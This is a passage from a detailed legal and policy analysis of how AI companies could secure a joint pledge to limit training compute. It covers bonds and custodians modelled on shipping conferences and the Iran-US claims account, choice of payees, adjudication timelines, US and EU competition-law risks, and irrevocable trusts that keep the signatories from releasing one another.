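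The regulator dismissed the complaint in February 1986, and Medafrica let its deadlines for appeal and arbitration pass. A year later, in *Medafrica Line, S.P.A. v. American West African Freight Conference*, Lasker (1987) lifted the ban on collecting and ordered the insurer behind the bond to pay the $150,000, despite the insurer's argument that the delay had caused the conference no loss. The conference could then pursue the $9.1 million, almost three years after the court had stopped it from collecting.

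Medafrica obtained that delay with a bond worth 1.6% of the penalty. At the same rate, an AI company could delay a $5.4 billion payment by posting an $89 million bond. If it earned 12% a year on the unpaid $5.4 billion, it would make about $2.2 billion over three years.

Security posted in advance would remove most of that gain. Article 25 did not require any, so the Trans-Pacific conference had to collect each fine from a member that disputed it. The industry was familiar with such security, though. The United Nations *Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences* (Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, 1974) requires a line joining a conference to deposit a financial guarantee if the conference agreement calls for one. The guarantee covers whatever the line owes if it leaves or is suspended or expelled. The treaty also requires conferences to let someone with no connection to any member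 impartially review decisions about breaches.

If States Marine had posted such a guarantee, the conference could have taken the $25,000 while the lawsuits continued, but it would have had to return the money in 1963. The AI companies' custodian must also be able to return the money if the adjudicator turns out to have been wrong.

### The Iran–United States security account

The best precedent for a custodian that two distrustful parties accepted comes from the Iran hostage crisis. Militants in Tehran took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, and the US government froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. The two governments did not negotiate directly, so Algeria mediated. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, the United States moved almost $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria then certified that all 52 remaining hostages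 had left Iran, which triggered the release of the money.

The Accords also created a security account for American companies and citizens with claims against Iran. Half of certain later transfers of frozen money went into it until the balance reached $1 billion. Iran had to add money whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and would get back whatever remained after all awards against it were paid.

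| Role | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Holder of the money | A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank |
| Authority to instruct the holder | Algeria's central bank |
| Adjudicator | A nine-member tribunal in The Hague, with three members appointed by each government and three from other countries |
| Payee | Any American claimant who won an award |

When the tribunal made an award, its president notified Algeria's central bank, which told the Dutch bank to pay. Each government appointed some of the tribunal's members, but neither could block a payment by refusing to sign. American claimants have received more than $2 billion through this system.

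The arrangement worked less well once the account needed more money. For about ten years, Iran could top it up from interest already earned. The balance then fell below $500 million in late 1992, and Iran stopped adding to it. In 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach of its duty to top up the account ever since. The $1 billion had been secure because it was already in the account, but nothing secured Iran's promise to add more. The AI companies should therefore deposit the full sum at the start, and treat any duty to make up later losses in the fund as much weaker protection.

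The tribunal would also be far too slow for the AI companies, since some claims took decades. But it had thousands of commercial disputes to decide, while the companies' adjudicator would usually have to answer a single question about one training run.

### Who could hold the AI companies' money

| Custodian | Independence | Safety of the money | Who could block or force a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
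| Commercial bank or trust company | Good, unless it does other business with the companies | Cash depends on the bank's solvency; government bills in a separate client account do not | Courts and governments where it operates |
| Court | Very good | Very good | The judge |
| National treasury | Weak, because the state regulates the companies and buys from them | Very good | The government |
| International body | Good | Good | Its member states |
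| Industry association | Poor, because the companies run it | Depends on where it keeps the money | Its members |
| Smart contract | Good, if nobody can alter the program | Depends on the program and the digital currency | Whoever reports the breach; sometimes the currency's issuer |

Courts routinely hold disputed money, but usually only after somebody has sued, so three companies can't simply hire a court as a custodian before any dispute exists.

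A government treasury won't go bankrupt while holding the three deposits, which total $16.2 billion. But the government may want one of the companies to win a military contract or stay ahead of foreign rivals, and a company that is owed money may find the government hard to sue. International bodies avoid some of this pressure and often have immunity from national courts, but they mostly serve states, so the companies would probably need a government to sponsor them.

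The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already knows the companies. But members that fund an association and choose its leaders can also influence how it handles their money. If the Forum held the money, the AI companies would be in much the same position as the shipping lines that judged each other by vote.

A smart contract is a program on a shared digital ledger that transfers money when it receives a specified message. It would pay within minutes, and no court order could delay the payment. But somebody still has to count the chips and send the message, so it replaces only the custodian. Its speed is also a danger if the message is wrong or the program has a flaw. In 2016 an attacker exploited an error in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and drained about a third of its money. Digital currencies can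 also lose value. In March 2023 the dollar-backed USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after its issuer disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were in a failed bank.

#### Banks that also lend to the companies or sell their shares

A commercial bank or trust company is the most practical custodian, but its other business can influence it. If the banks that sold Anthropic's $81.3 billion of shares charged 1%, they earned about $0.8 billion. At the annual rate Ireland paid to run the Apple fund, holding all three deposits for nine months would earn a custodian only about $5 million. A bank that hoped to manage the next share sale would have good reason to side with the company against the adjudicator's decision.

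A lender has another reason to resist paying out $5.4 billion of the company's money, because doing so makes the company less able to repay its loans. The bank that issues a letter of credit always has this conflict, since it must recover the money from the penalised company. The custodian should therefore be a separate institution that presents the adjudicator's decision to the issuing bank and receives the payment.

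Large AI companies do business with so many banks that it may be impossible to find a custodian with no ties to any of them. The contract could exclude any bank that has lent to a signatory or sold its securities in the previous two years, and bar the custodian from doing either for a year afterwards. The companies could accept a more distant connection if the custodian only has to check that the adjudicator's decision carries the right signatures, since a conflict of interest is far more dangerous in the adjudicator, which weighs evidence.

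The custodian's location also matters, because a bank has to obey the authorities where it operates. After President Reagan froze Libyan assets in 1986, the American bank Bankers Trust refused to repay a Libyan bank's deposits. An English judge ordered it to pay about $292 million, in part because English law governed the account in London, so the bank faced a court order to make a payment its own government had forbidden. A custodian with no American parent would be less exposed to that conflict, though a British or Swiss one would still have to obey its own government.

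### Who should receive a forfeited deposit

Rivals are the natural payees, because they lose customers when another company breaches its pledge, and a payment that compensates them is easier to defend under the penalty rule. But if two rivals share $5.4 billion, each receives $2.7 billion. Any tactic that raises the chance of a mistaken forfeiture by one percentage point is then worth $27 million to each of them, enough to justify heavy spending on lawyers and investigators.

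The money could also speed up the race. At the price assumed earlier, $2.50 per chip per hour, $2.7 billion would rent 200,000 chips for 225 days, enough for almost four training runs at the limit.

Rivals already have reason to watch one another closely, since exposing a real breach stops a competitor's head start. This weakens the usual argument for paying them, which is that payment would make them watch. They may even have too much reason to complain, because the draft contract requires a company to stop its run as soon as it receives a notice, so even a false accusation can slow it down. Only the evaluator should be able to send that notice, and rivals should have to take their evidence to the evaluator.

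A charity that funds AI safety research would put the money to a more fitting use, but forfeiting the deposit might then hurt the company less. Suppose the company values each dollar the charity receives at 20 cents, because it supports the cause and hopes for good publicity. It then loses, on balance, only 80% of the deposit, so the deposit has to rise from $5.4 billion to $6.7 billion to deter the same breach.

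Such a charity could also give the evaluator a conflict of interest. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors set up a fund for AI safety research with a little over $10 million. A payment of $5.4 billion would be hundreds of times larger, and an evaluator that depended on research grants could expect to benefit from finding a breach. Paying a charity in another field, such as vaccines or disaster relief, would avoid this problem.

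The state can claim to represent the people whom a forbidden run endangers. A payment of $5.4 billion is less than a thousandth of what the US government spends in a year, so the government would have little financial reason to find a breach. It might have a political reason, particularly if the company had opposed it. The state has the best legal claim to the full sum if a legislature makes the bond a condition of training, as Rhode Island did with its railway. Without such a law, the payment would be a gift to the regulator.

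The companies could also arrange for nobody to benefit, but this is difficult. If the custodian bought government bonds and cancelled them, the state would owe less, so the payment would amount to a gift to the state. If the custodian cancelled new shares that the company had pledged, the existing shareholders would lose nothing. Idle computing capacity is the only form of security that works well without a payee. A cash payment that helps nobody would also make it easier to argue that the clause exists only to punish.

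Charities outside AI are the best recipients for cash, although paying them makes the clause harder to defend in court. The 2015 English cases both concerned payments that benefited the other party to the contract. The AI companies would have to persuade the arbitrators that paying a charity protects their interest in one another's restraint as well as paying each other would. That argument would be much weaker in New York or California, where judges look for the claimant's own loss.

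### An allocation for the three companies

| Role | Who fills it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The evaluator | All three companies pay its fees in advance through the custodian, whatever it finds |
| Adjudicator | Three people chosen by an arbitration institution before the pledge begins | None has worked for a signatory in the past three years or owns its shares directly |
| Reviewer | A separate panel of London arbitrators | It sees only evidence that the accused company or its lawyer has seen |
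| Custodian | A trust company without an American parent | It acts only on signed decisions and has no power to question them |
| Payee | Several charities outside AI, named in the contract | They take no part in the case |

The ban on owning shares applies only to direct holdings because almost anyone with a pension owns some Alphabet shares through an index fund. The adjudicators should include an engineer who understands training logs and a lawyer who has run fast hearings. All three adjudicators should be on call for the whole nine months, since choosing them after an accusation would let the accused company delay. Like the shipping lines, the companies should cover the evaluator's legal liability for honest mistakes, because few evaluators could survive a lawsuit over $5.4 billion.

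The AI companies could model their deadline for deciding disputes on British construction law. Since 1998, either party to most building contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser has to pay straight away but can argue the case again later in court or arbitration.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends its notice and the company stops the run |
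| 10 | The company's time to reply ends |
| 20 | The evaluator finishes its inspection and refers the case to the adjudicator |
| 48 | The adjudicator decides |
| About 59 | The bank has paid and the custodian holds the cash |
| 76 | The company's time to request a review ends |
| 196 | The arbitrators decide, and the custodian either pays the charities or returns the money with interest |

The payment clause would need to change slightly so that the custodian takes the money when the adjudicator finds a breach but pays the charities only after the review. A company found in breach would lose the use of $5.4 billion within about two months. If it was innocent, it would get the money back four and a half months later, having lost about $160 million at the 8% cost of capital assumed earlier.

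The review makes the pledge much cheaper to join. Suppose it corrects four in five mistaken forfeitures but also wrongly clears 5% of the companies that broke the pledge. The chance of false forfeiture, f, falls from 5% to 1%, while the chance that a breach costs the company its money, q, falls from 0.7 to about 0.67. The smallest deposit hardly changes, at $5.3 billion. With a letter of credit that costs 1% a year, the least an agreement must be worth to each company for joining to be worthwhile falls from $0.31 billion to about $0.10 billion.

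The adjudicator and the arbitrators also need a clearer standard of proof than the Neutral Body had. Let w be the harm from penalising an innocent company and m the harm from letting a guilty one go. If p is the probability that the company broke the pledge, a finding of breach does less expected harm than an acquittal when

p > w/(w + m)

If penalising an innocent company is as bad as letting a guilty one off, the threshold for finding a breach is a 50% probability, the ordinary civil standard. If penalising an innocent company is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%.

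The adjudicator can use the ordinary standard of proof, because a mistake costs an innocent company about $160 million and the arbitrators can correct it. The final payment to the charities can't be undone, so the arbitrators should require a probability closer to 75%, which the contract could express as "clearly more probable than not". A much stricter standard would weaken the deterrent. If it lowered q to 0.5, the deposit would have to rise to about $7.1 billion.

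At either stage, if the company can't produce its chip logs, the people deciding the case should be free to conclude that the logs would have shown a breach.

The contract also has to say what happens if the adjudicator misses the deadline. If a late decision released the deposit, the accused company would gain by flooding the adjudicator with documents. A substitute panel should take over and decide within 14 days, while the run stays stopped and the security stays in place.

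## Staying within competition law

The terms that make the pledge enforceable also make it easier to prove that three rivals agreed to limit their compute. Congress exempted the shipping conferences from antitrust law, but AI companies have no such exemption. If their pledge breaks competition law, customers can sue for damages, and a company that exceeded the compute limit can argue that it doesn't have to pay the penalty because the pledge was illegal.

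### Two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few types of agreement, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any harm or had a good purpose. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition. The companies can respond by showing that the agreement benefits competition, but they still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

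The legal test a court applies can decide the case. Holland & Knight, a US law firm, thinks safety arguments are unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a bare limit on output.

A joint limit on training runs resembles an agreement to limit output, because three competitors are agreeing to release better models later. The companies could reply that they have limited research rather than sales, since each can still sell its existing models without limit. But in 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution-control equipment, which also involved slowing research. The car makers settled without a trial, so no court decided which legal test applied.

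Courts are also more reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or when a product can't exist unless competitors agree on some limits, as in a sports league. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help AI companies argue for the rule of reason on this basis.

### How a deposit helps to prove the agreement

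The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to prove an agreement. This is a difficulty for the first lawsuit over an AI slowdown. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on Amodei's September essay and the approving replies his rivals posted that day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. The defendants can answer that praising an essay is not making a deal, but companies that had signed a contract and posted security could not use that defence.

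In June, Felstead argued that to work, a joint pause needs commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, and that these same features establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

The security would also help customers prove harm. In a recent case against Google, described in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), consumers claimed that agreements making Google the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The AI companies' contract would create such evidence because each company files the planned size of its runs with the evaluator. The companies also keep estimates of what an early model would earn, to defend the $5.4 billion against the penalty rule, and subscribers could use these estimates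 to show how much the pledge held back.

Courts can count private enforcement itself against an agreement. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild audited members' books, fined those who broke its rules and ran its own tribunals. The Supreme Court ruled against the scheme and objected that the guild was acting as an "extra-governmental agency". A custodian holding $16.2 billion on an adjudicator's instructions would invite the same objection.

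A deposit doesn't make a lawful pledge unlawful, because the offence lies in the agreement. It might help a little under the rule of reason, since a pledge that everyone can safely ignore restrains the honest companies without reducing the danger. But a deposit makes losing in court more likely. Successful plaintiffs receive three times their damages, and each defendant can be liable for the whole award. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a court finds that customers lost $2 billion. The award would be $6 billion, so if the three companies shared it equally, the risk would cost each of them $0.2 billion on average. The pledge would then have to be worth at least about $0.30 billion to each company, up from about $0.10 billion.

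### Safety as a defence

An engineers' association once banned its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition produces better results, and that judges could not exempt an industry because it believed competition was harmful. The Court was applying the rule of reason, so the AI companies could persuade a court to use that test and still be unable to rely on safety as a defense.

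The companies could try to distinguish the engineers' case by arguing that AI's catastrophic risks fall mostly on outsiders. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by evaluations more charitably for that reason. However, a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The Court kept to its position in 1990, when it ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

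A more promising argument is that safety benefits competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Under that doctrine, competitors can accept a limit that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. For instance, two bakeries that open a shop together may agree not to open competing shops next door.

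The three AI companies have no joint business for the limit on training to support, because that limit is the main thing they have agreed on. Their case would be stronger if they ran a joint testing programme and could show that its results become useless once new models outgrow the tests. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge made a similar point to Clubic, saying the companies should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence.

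There is some precedent for counting a social benefit if customers get a better product or more choice. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court let universities that had agreed on financial aid argue that the agreement made it easier for poorer students to attend. But one contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of competition experts, warned that if safety could excuse a restraint, agencies would soon be asked to weigh many other social aims.

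### Whether a court would enforce the payment

If the adjudicator finds that a company exceeded the compute limit and the bank pays $5.4 billion to the custodian, the company's best argument for recovering the money may be that the pledge was illegal from the start.

American courts don't always excuse people from paying what they owe under a contract because it is connected with a cartel. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sale was part of a plan to keep other onions off the market. The Supreme Court made him pay because he had bought the onions at a fair price, and paying for them didn't enforce the restriction. In *Continental Wall Paper v. Louis Voight* (1909), by contrast, the Court refused to help a cartel collect the inflated price of its wallpaper from a customer, because a judgment for the cartel would have carried out the illegal scheme.

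*Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982) is the case closest to the AI companies' position. Kaiser had promised a miners' union that it would pay into the union's health and pension funds whenever it bought coal from certain other producers. When the funds sued for the money, Kaiser replied that the promise violated antitrust and labour law. The Supreme Court held that Kaiser could raise this defence, because courts don't enforce a promise that is itself illegal. The AI companies' forfeited deposit would serve only to enforce the limit on training, not to pay for goods, so if the limit is illegal, courts probably won't enforce the payment either. The case also suggests that naming charities as payees won't make the payment enforceable, since Kaiser's money would have gone to sick and retired miners.

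If the money has already been paid, American and English courts may treat it differently. American courts often leave money where it is when both sides took part in the illegality, which would favour charities that had already received it. English courts are more willing to reverse the payment. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), a man had paid £620,000 for bets on shares using inside information. The bets never took place, and the UK Supreme Court let him recover his money despite the illegal purpose. The draft contract is governed by English law, so a company that had lost its deposit under it would rely on that case.

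This uncertainty weakens the deterrent. Let u be the chance that a court declares the pledge illegal and returns the deposit. The smallest useful deposit then becomes

D = G/((1 − u)(q − f))

The $5.4 billion deposit has to rise to $7.2 billion at u = 0.25 and to $10.8 billion at u = 0.5. The larger deposit would be much harder to defend under the penalty rule.

A letter of credit may not secure payment if the pledge behind it breaks competition law. In *Mahonia v JP Morgan Chase* (2003), a bank refused to pay under a letter of credit, arguing that the letter supported an illegal Enron accounting scheme. An English judge let that defence go to trial, where it failed on the facts. Arbitration also offers limited protection. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to decide antitrust claims but left American courts free to review an award when asked to enforce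 it.

### What the custodian and the adjudicator risk

A firm can break cartel law without competing in the market. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand sold no plastic additives, but it organised meetings for companies that made them and supplied those companies with sales data. The European Commission fined it €348,000, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2015.

American law can also hold outsiders liable for an agreement among competitors. In 2015 an appeal court held Apple liable for organising a price agreement among five book publishers, even though Apple wasn't a publisher. A custodian that knowingly pays out money to enforce an illegal limit would be at risk, and so would an evaluator that orders a company to stop training. Arbitrators are usually immune from lawsuits over their decisions, but the companies' adjudicators might not count as arbitrators.

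The risk of owing a share of a $6 billion award is unacceptable to a custodian that earns about $5 million. The custodian will probably ask the companies to promise to cover any losses, but a court may refuse to enforce that promise as well. The custodian may therefore insist on written assurance from the authorities before it accepts the money.

### The evaluator pledge and the compute limit compared

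Holland & Knight points out that a company can admit outside evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. It can also post a deposit on its own, by promising $150 million to a charity or the evaluator if it refuses access. A company that acts alone makes no agreement with its rivals that section 1 could prohibit.

| | Admitting an evaluator | Staying under the compute limit |
|---|---|---|
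| Effect on customers | Little or none | Better models arrive later |
| Likely test if rivals agree | Rule of reason | Possibly illegal per se |
| Main legal danger | The evaluator passes release dates or prices between rivals | The limit itself |
| Can a company secure it alone? | Yes | Yes, but its rivals can carry on training |
| Overall risk | Low | High |

The companies should put the two promises in separate contracts with separate deposits, so that the evaluator pledge survives if a court strikes down the limit. However, the penalty for a long refusal is $5.4 billion only because the refusal may hide a forbidden run, so without the limit only the $150 million would be easy to justify.

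OpenAI's charter shows how one company's promise can become an agreement between two. The company says it will stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that comes close to building AI as capable as people. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to its help. The two companies might then have an agreement to limit output.

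### Possible routes for the three companies

Each of the three companies could sign a separate contract with the evaluator instead of a joint contract with the other two. Felstead considers this easier to defend. His main concern is that one company's failed test would stop another company's work, but that doesn't happen under the companies' pledge.

But a court can infer an agreement from separate contracts if each company signed knowing that the others would. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors the same letter with all their names on it, and the Supreme Court treated their matching responses as a conspiracy. According to Legal 500, an appeal court in July 2026 revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates through shared software, partly because each casino allegedly knew its competitors were supplying private data. Another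 appeal court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025.

To be reasonably safe under competition law, each AI company's contract would have to take effect whether or not its rivals signed. The contracts could then no longer require everyone to pay in before anyone is bound, so a company would risk $5.4 billion without assurance that the others were waiting.

The companies could seek a business review letter by sending the draft contract to the Justice Department and asking whether it would sue. The department can say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Felstead suspects that AI companies haven't asked because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and it doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes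 that guidance and letters can still influence a judge in a private case. A letter would also give the custodian some of the reassurance it needs.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects. If the partners notify the authorities, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Joint safety tests would probably qualify. The compute limit probably wouldn't, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products and most that restrict a partner's other research. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. On the earlier figures, limiting damages to the actual loss would reduce the award from $6 billion to $2 billion, and each company's average cost from $0.2 billion to about $0.07 billion.

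The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about computer attacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar law for AI could protect warnings about dangerous models, but the three companies also need permission to wait for one another. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closer to providing this. It gives companies a defence to antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

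A law that required developers to pause would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying it isn't a conspiracy.

### What Washington has done since September 2026

American antitrust agencies had no current guidelines on cooperation between competitors when the slowdown debate began. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They were still working on the replacement in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). The old guidelines would have helped little, since one of their safe zones covered only companies with a combined market share of 20% or less.

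In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Three days later, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

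The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said on 17 September that it was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity for AI, and that any leading laboratory could have a meeting. None had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The department's guidance of 3 December concerns how companies use AI and comply with existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

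US Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. One unnamed source said the text had gone into the annual defence bill (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). As described, the exemption wouldn't cover a limit on training.

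Other senators discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions and letting the commerce secretary send in auditors. President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so the bill's chances looked poor (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance or quick review letters. Such guidance would suit shared testing better than a pause backed by bonds or escrow. Former antitrust chief Jonathan Kanter says the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety, but according to Mondaq, he distinguishes it from cartel-like conduct.

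### The position in the European Union

Three American companies that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Its examples include limits on "technical development", which describes the compute limit well. The authorities can also act against concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal contract, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in discussing pricing software.

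In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three had worked together on the technology, and Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The AI companies could say that they are slowing down to make their products safer, whereas the car makers held back a cleaner technology. That difference helps their defence, but the case shows that the Commission will treat an agreement to restrain technical progress as a cartel.

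EU law provides for such a defence more clearly than American law does. An agreement is lawful under Article 101(3) if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The companies have to prove all four conditions. They could argue that safer models are better products and that six months is a short delay. They would find it harder to show that consumers gain enough to make up for waiting, since much of the benefit goes to people who don't use the models. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept some wider benefits from environmental agreements, provided that the consumers harmed by the agreement are among those who benefit. The companies could ask the Commission for informal guidance on whether the same reasoning applies to AI.

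If the defence fails, Article 101 makes the agreement void, and courts in EU countries must refuse to uphold an arbitration award that enforces it. The Commission can also fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the maximum fine is $7 billion, which could be more than it would forfeit by breaking the pledge.

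## Preventing the signatories from releasing or escaping the security

A deposit stops one company from cheating the other two, but it does nothing if all three want to abandon the pledge. Suppose a developer that never signed releases a better model than any of theirs in the third month. In the earlier example, holding back cost each company €60 million, and each company's restraint was worth €30 million to each of the three. If the new release halves that benefit to €15 million, each company gets €45 million from the three companies' restraint and loses €15 million overall by keeping the pledge. The three can then sign a cancellation, and the custodian has to return their $16.2 billion. The public may still be safer if they wait, but it is not a party to the contract and cannot block the cancellation.

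A term requiring every company to sign any change to the contract would prevent one caught above the compute limit from claiming that its rivals had agreed by phone to raise it. But the term wouldn't stop all three companies from signing a change. Lord Sumption quoted the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1919 statement that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it" in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), in which the UK Supreme Court enforced a similar term. A firm that owed more than £12,000 for its London office claimed that the landlord's credit controller had agreed by telephone to let it pay later, but the contract said that changes took effect only if both sides signed them.

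### A payee whose consent the companies need

The companies could promise to pay an outsider if they cancel the pledge. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, explains why one outsider isn't enough. If the outsider is a charity and cancelling is worth $1 billion to each company, they can offer the charity $50 million to waive its rights. The charity expects to receive nothing if they all keep the pledge, so it gains by accepting.

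Charities outside AI make good payees because they have no stake in finding a breach, but they are especially easy to buy off because they have no stake in the pledge either. The trustees of a vaccine charity, for example, would find it hard to justify refusing $50 million for the sake of AI safety. Schelling suggested using a specialist whose business depends on a reputation for never releasing anyone, though such a firm would first have to build that reputation.

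English law at least lets the companies give an outsider a veto over changes to its right to enforce the contract. Section 1 of the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* allows an outsider to enforce a contract term if the contract says so and identifies the outsider by name, class or description. Once the outsider has told the companies that it accepts the term, section 2 bars them from cancelling or altering that right without its consent. The charities should therefore send each company a written acceptance on the first day.

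Careless drafting could remove this protection, because the parties can reserve the power to cancel without the outsider's consent. English commercial contracts often contain a standard clause reserving this power, which the companies' lawyers would have to leave out. The Act's *Explanatory Notes* (1999) state that section 2 doesn't affect terms that let one party make changes alone. If the contract allowed a company to revise its own compute limit, the charities would have no veto over the revision.

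American law also lets parties make an irrevocable promise to an outsider if the contract clearly says so. If the contract is silent, whether the parties can cancel the promise depends on the state. In Illinois, they can cancel until the outsider relies on the promise, sues on it or accepts it at a party's request (*Olson v. Etheridge*, Casebriefs). Pennsylvania has an older rule that protects the recipient of a gift more strongly, and its highest court called that rule settled law in *Biggins v. Shore* (Justia).

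### An irrevocable trust

Davis's solution is a trustee who acts for a large number of people. Suppose a developer agrees to build a shop's website for $100,000 and later demands $150,000. Under the original contract, the developer would owe the extra $50,000 to the trustee, so it has no reason to demand more. The trustee can't waive the debt unless every beneficiary agrees, and there may be thousands. The shop receives part of whatever the trustee recovers, so it has a reason to report the change.

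The AI companies could use a simpler version because they have already set the money aside. Each would place its deposit in a trust, which would return the money after the full term if the evaluator reported no breach. If the companies cancelled the agreement early, the money would stay in the trust to benefit, say, every public library in several countries.

Trust law sometimes lets the parties end a trust early. In the United States, the founder and all the beneficiaries can usually do so together, so Davis suggests that a shell company set up the trust and then dissolve, so that no founder remains to consent. In England, adult beneficiaries who own everything in a trust can end it without the founder. American courts are stricter if ending a trust early would defeat one of its main purposes, and Delaware law lets the founding document require an outsider's approval for any amendment. Delaware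 is therefore a better place than England to set up the trust, even if English law governs the pledge.

Davis found no sign that anyone had used this arrangement, and a court might dismiss it as a sham. It also blocks only binding changes to the contract, so the trustee would have no claim if the companies chose not to enforce their rights. The draft pledge removes much of that danger by having the evaluator act without waiting for a complaint. But the companies could still weaken the contract without ending it, for instance by raising the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ operations or appointing a more lenient evaluator. The trust should keep the deposits if they make either change without permission.

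A letter of credit offers some protection because, under standard banking rules, nobody can cancel an irrevocable letter without the consent of the bank and the beneficiary, which here is the custodian. The contract must therefore forbid the custodian from consenting solely at the three companies' request.

### Contracts with many outsiders

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes how a company could promise to reward its AI systems for being safe and useful. The systems can't sign or enforce a contract because the law doesn't treat them as persons, so the company signs a separate contract with each of several outsiders, who can each sue to enforce their own. Each outsider promises to recommend publicly that the AI systems work for the company, and the company promises to pay that outsider if the systems behave as agreed.

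Each person also promises the AI systems to spend the money as the systems ask. No court would enforce this second promise, so the systems would have to choose people they trust, preferably in several countries. Nardo, who credits the idea to the law professor Gabriel Weil, later wrote that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, rather than from the legal mechanism.

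The three AI companies can sue one another themselves, but if all three want to cancel the agreement, someone else needs to represent the public. Each company could sign separate contracts with 12 guardians, people in different countries who agree to review the evaluator's reports and publish their opinions. Any guardian could go to court to stop the custodian from returning the deposits early.

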